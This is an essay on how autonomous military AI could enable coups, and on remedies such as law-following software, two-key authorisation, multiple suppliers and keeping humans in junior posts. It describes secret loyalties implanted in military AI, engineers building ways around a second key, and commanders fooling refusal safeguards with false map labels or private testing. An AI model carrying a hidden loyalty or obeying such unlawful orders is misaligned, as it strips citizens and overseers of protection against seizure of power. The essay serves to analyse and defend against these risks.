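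Suppose a coup needs five battalions and fails if any one of them refuses. If each human commander has a 30 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the coup goes ahead about 17 percent of the time. If five copies of one program replace the commanders, they all refuse or all obey, so the same 30 percent chance of refusal lets the coup go ahead 70 percent of the time. The program would need about an 83 percent chance of refusing to provide the same protection as the five commanders.

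Real officers don't decide independently. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in "Seizing Power" (2014) that soldiers in a coup mainly try to be on the same side as each other, so they join whoever seems likely to win. De Gaulle's broadcast probably worked in part because each conscript knew that the others had heard it too. If officers wait to see what the rest do, they behave more like copies of one program, and the true figure for five officers is between 17 and 70 percent.

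### A force that one person controls

Refusal is central to "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that even dictators depend on other people to fight, govern and work for them, and that machines able to do those jobs would end this dependence. They expect the danger to be greatest in armed forces, where competition with other countries may lead governments to adopt autonomous weapons before safeguards are ready.

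They describe three ways this could help someone seize power:

- A head of state could have military AI built to obey him personally, whatever the law says.
- Someone who helps to develop the AI could give it a secret loyalty that tests don't detect.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces did not intervene. Even a mostly human army could therefore be at risk of a coup if it had a few drone-only battalions near the capital.

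The argument is weakest where it moves from removing soldiers to removing everyone who could refuse. Drones need people to arm and launch them. In the earlier example of 100 drones in the air, software replaced 400 crew members, but 30 technicians remained. Those 30 can stop the force by staying at home. However, they are much easier to bribe, threaten or replace than 400 people, and they may not know where the drones are going.

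If one organisation controlled all the drones, its commander would have more power than any general has now. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command need not lead to that. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that regional commanders are to choose their own mixes of systems, which would leave control of the drones divided among several commanders, as control of battalions is today.

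### Software that refuses

One remedy is to build the refusal into the software. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in "Law-Following AI" (2025) that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for order them to. They warn that agents without this limit would be perfect henchmen. With it, every copy of the software acting as company commander would refuse to attack protesters.

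Such software could refuse criminal orders more dependably than people do. Christopher Browning's history "Ordinary Men" (1992) describes how a German police major in occupied Poland gave his battalion of nearly 500 men the chance to withdraw before they shot some 1,500 Jews. About a dozen stepped forward at first, and more dropped out once the killing began, but most took part. Software that refused 95 percent of such orders would do far better than that battalion.

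This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that human soldiers reliably refuse. It is weaker against Davidson and colleagues, because their argument depends only on a ruler being unsure whether his soldiers will obey. A ruler who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a mutiny may never give the order, so soldiers can restrain him without refusing one. Software restrains him in the same way only if he can't find out beforehand whether it will obey. If he can test it in private, he can keep changing it until it does.

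A commander could deceive a program designed to refuse unlawful orders. Whether an attack is lawful depends on facts, and a program that refuses to attack a parliament might attack it if its map labels the building a terrorist headquarters. Soldiers standing outside would recognise the parliament. In wartime, an enemy could exploit the same safeguard by making military targets look like hospitals.

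Mistaken refusals would be common too. If the 273 nodes in the earlier example handled 8,736 requests an hour and wrongly refused 1 percent of them, they would make about 87 mistaken refusals an hour. Three people could review them all at ninety seconds each. This arrangement is reasonable in a war, but people plotting a coup would start by appointing their own reviewers, who could then overrule legitimate refusals.

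It's also unclear who should decide what the software refuses. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon decided to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company. Senator Elissa Slotkin said at the May hearing that private companies shouldn't set the rules and that Congress should provide limits. A ban on unlawful orders would be compatible with "any lawful use", at least on paper, because it would block only what the law already forbids.

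OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon shows how easily such a limit can miss command software. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that the company forbids the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons and enforces this by keeping its models in data centres. The reasoning is that a weapon has to carry its own model to make decisions in real time. But a battalion node that replans every two hours could use a model in a data centre whenever it had a connection, so this restriction wouldn't keep the model out of the chain of command.

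### Dividing the authority

Another remedy is to require several people to agree before the force can act. American nuclear missile crews already need two officers to launch. A country could require two keys before armed drones operate on its own territory, one held by the head of government and the other by a court or a committee of parliament. The delay would matter little, since using armed force at home is seldom as urgent as stopping a missile. Defences that shoot down incoming missiles and drones could be exempt.

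The keys help only if the software checks them. An engineer who added a secret loyalty could also add a way around the second key, so people who don't answer to the head of government would have to inspect the code and every update. NSPM-11 limits who could hold a key. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system that the forces depend on, which probably rules out a supplier as a key holder, though the order doesn't rule out a court or Congress.

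Davidson and colleagues also want capabilities shared among several independent parties. An army could do this by buying the software for different battalions from different companies. A ruler would then have to corrupt several programs to control the force. If each of the five battalions in the example used a different program with an independent 30 percent chance of refusing, the chance of a successful coup would fall back to 17 percent.

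Keeping people in some junior posts would be simpler. A captain and a few soldiers assigned to each drone company could see where the drones were going and refuse to launch them. They would slow the company somewhat and could still obey an unlawful order, but a ruler couldn't remove their doubts overnight with a software update.
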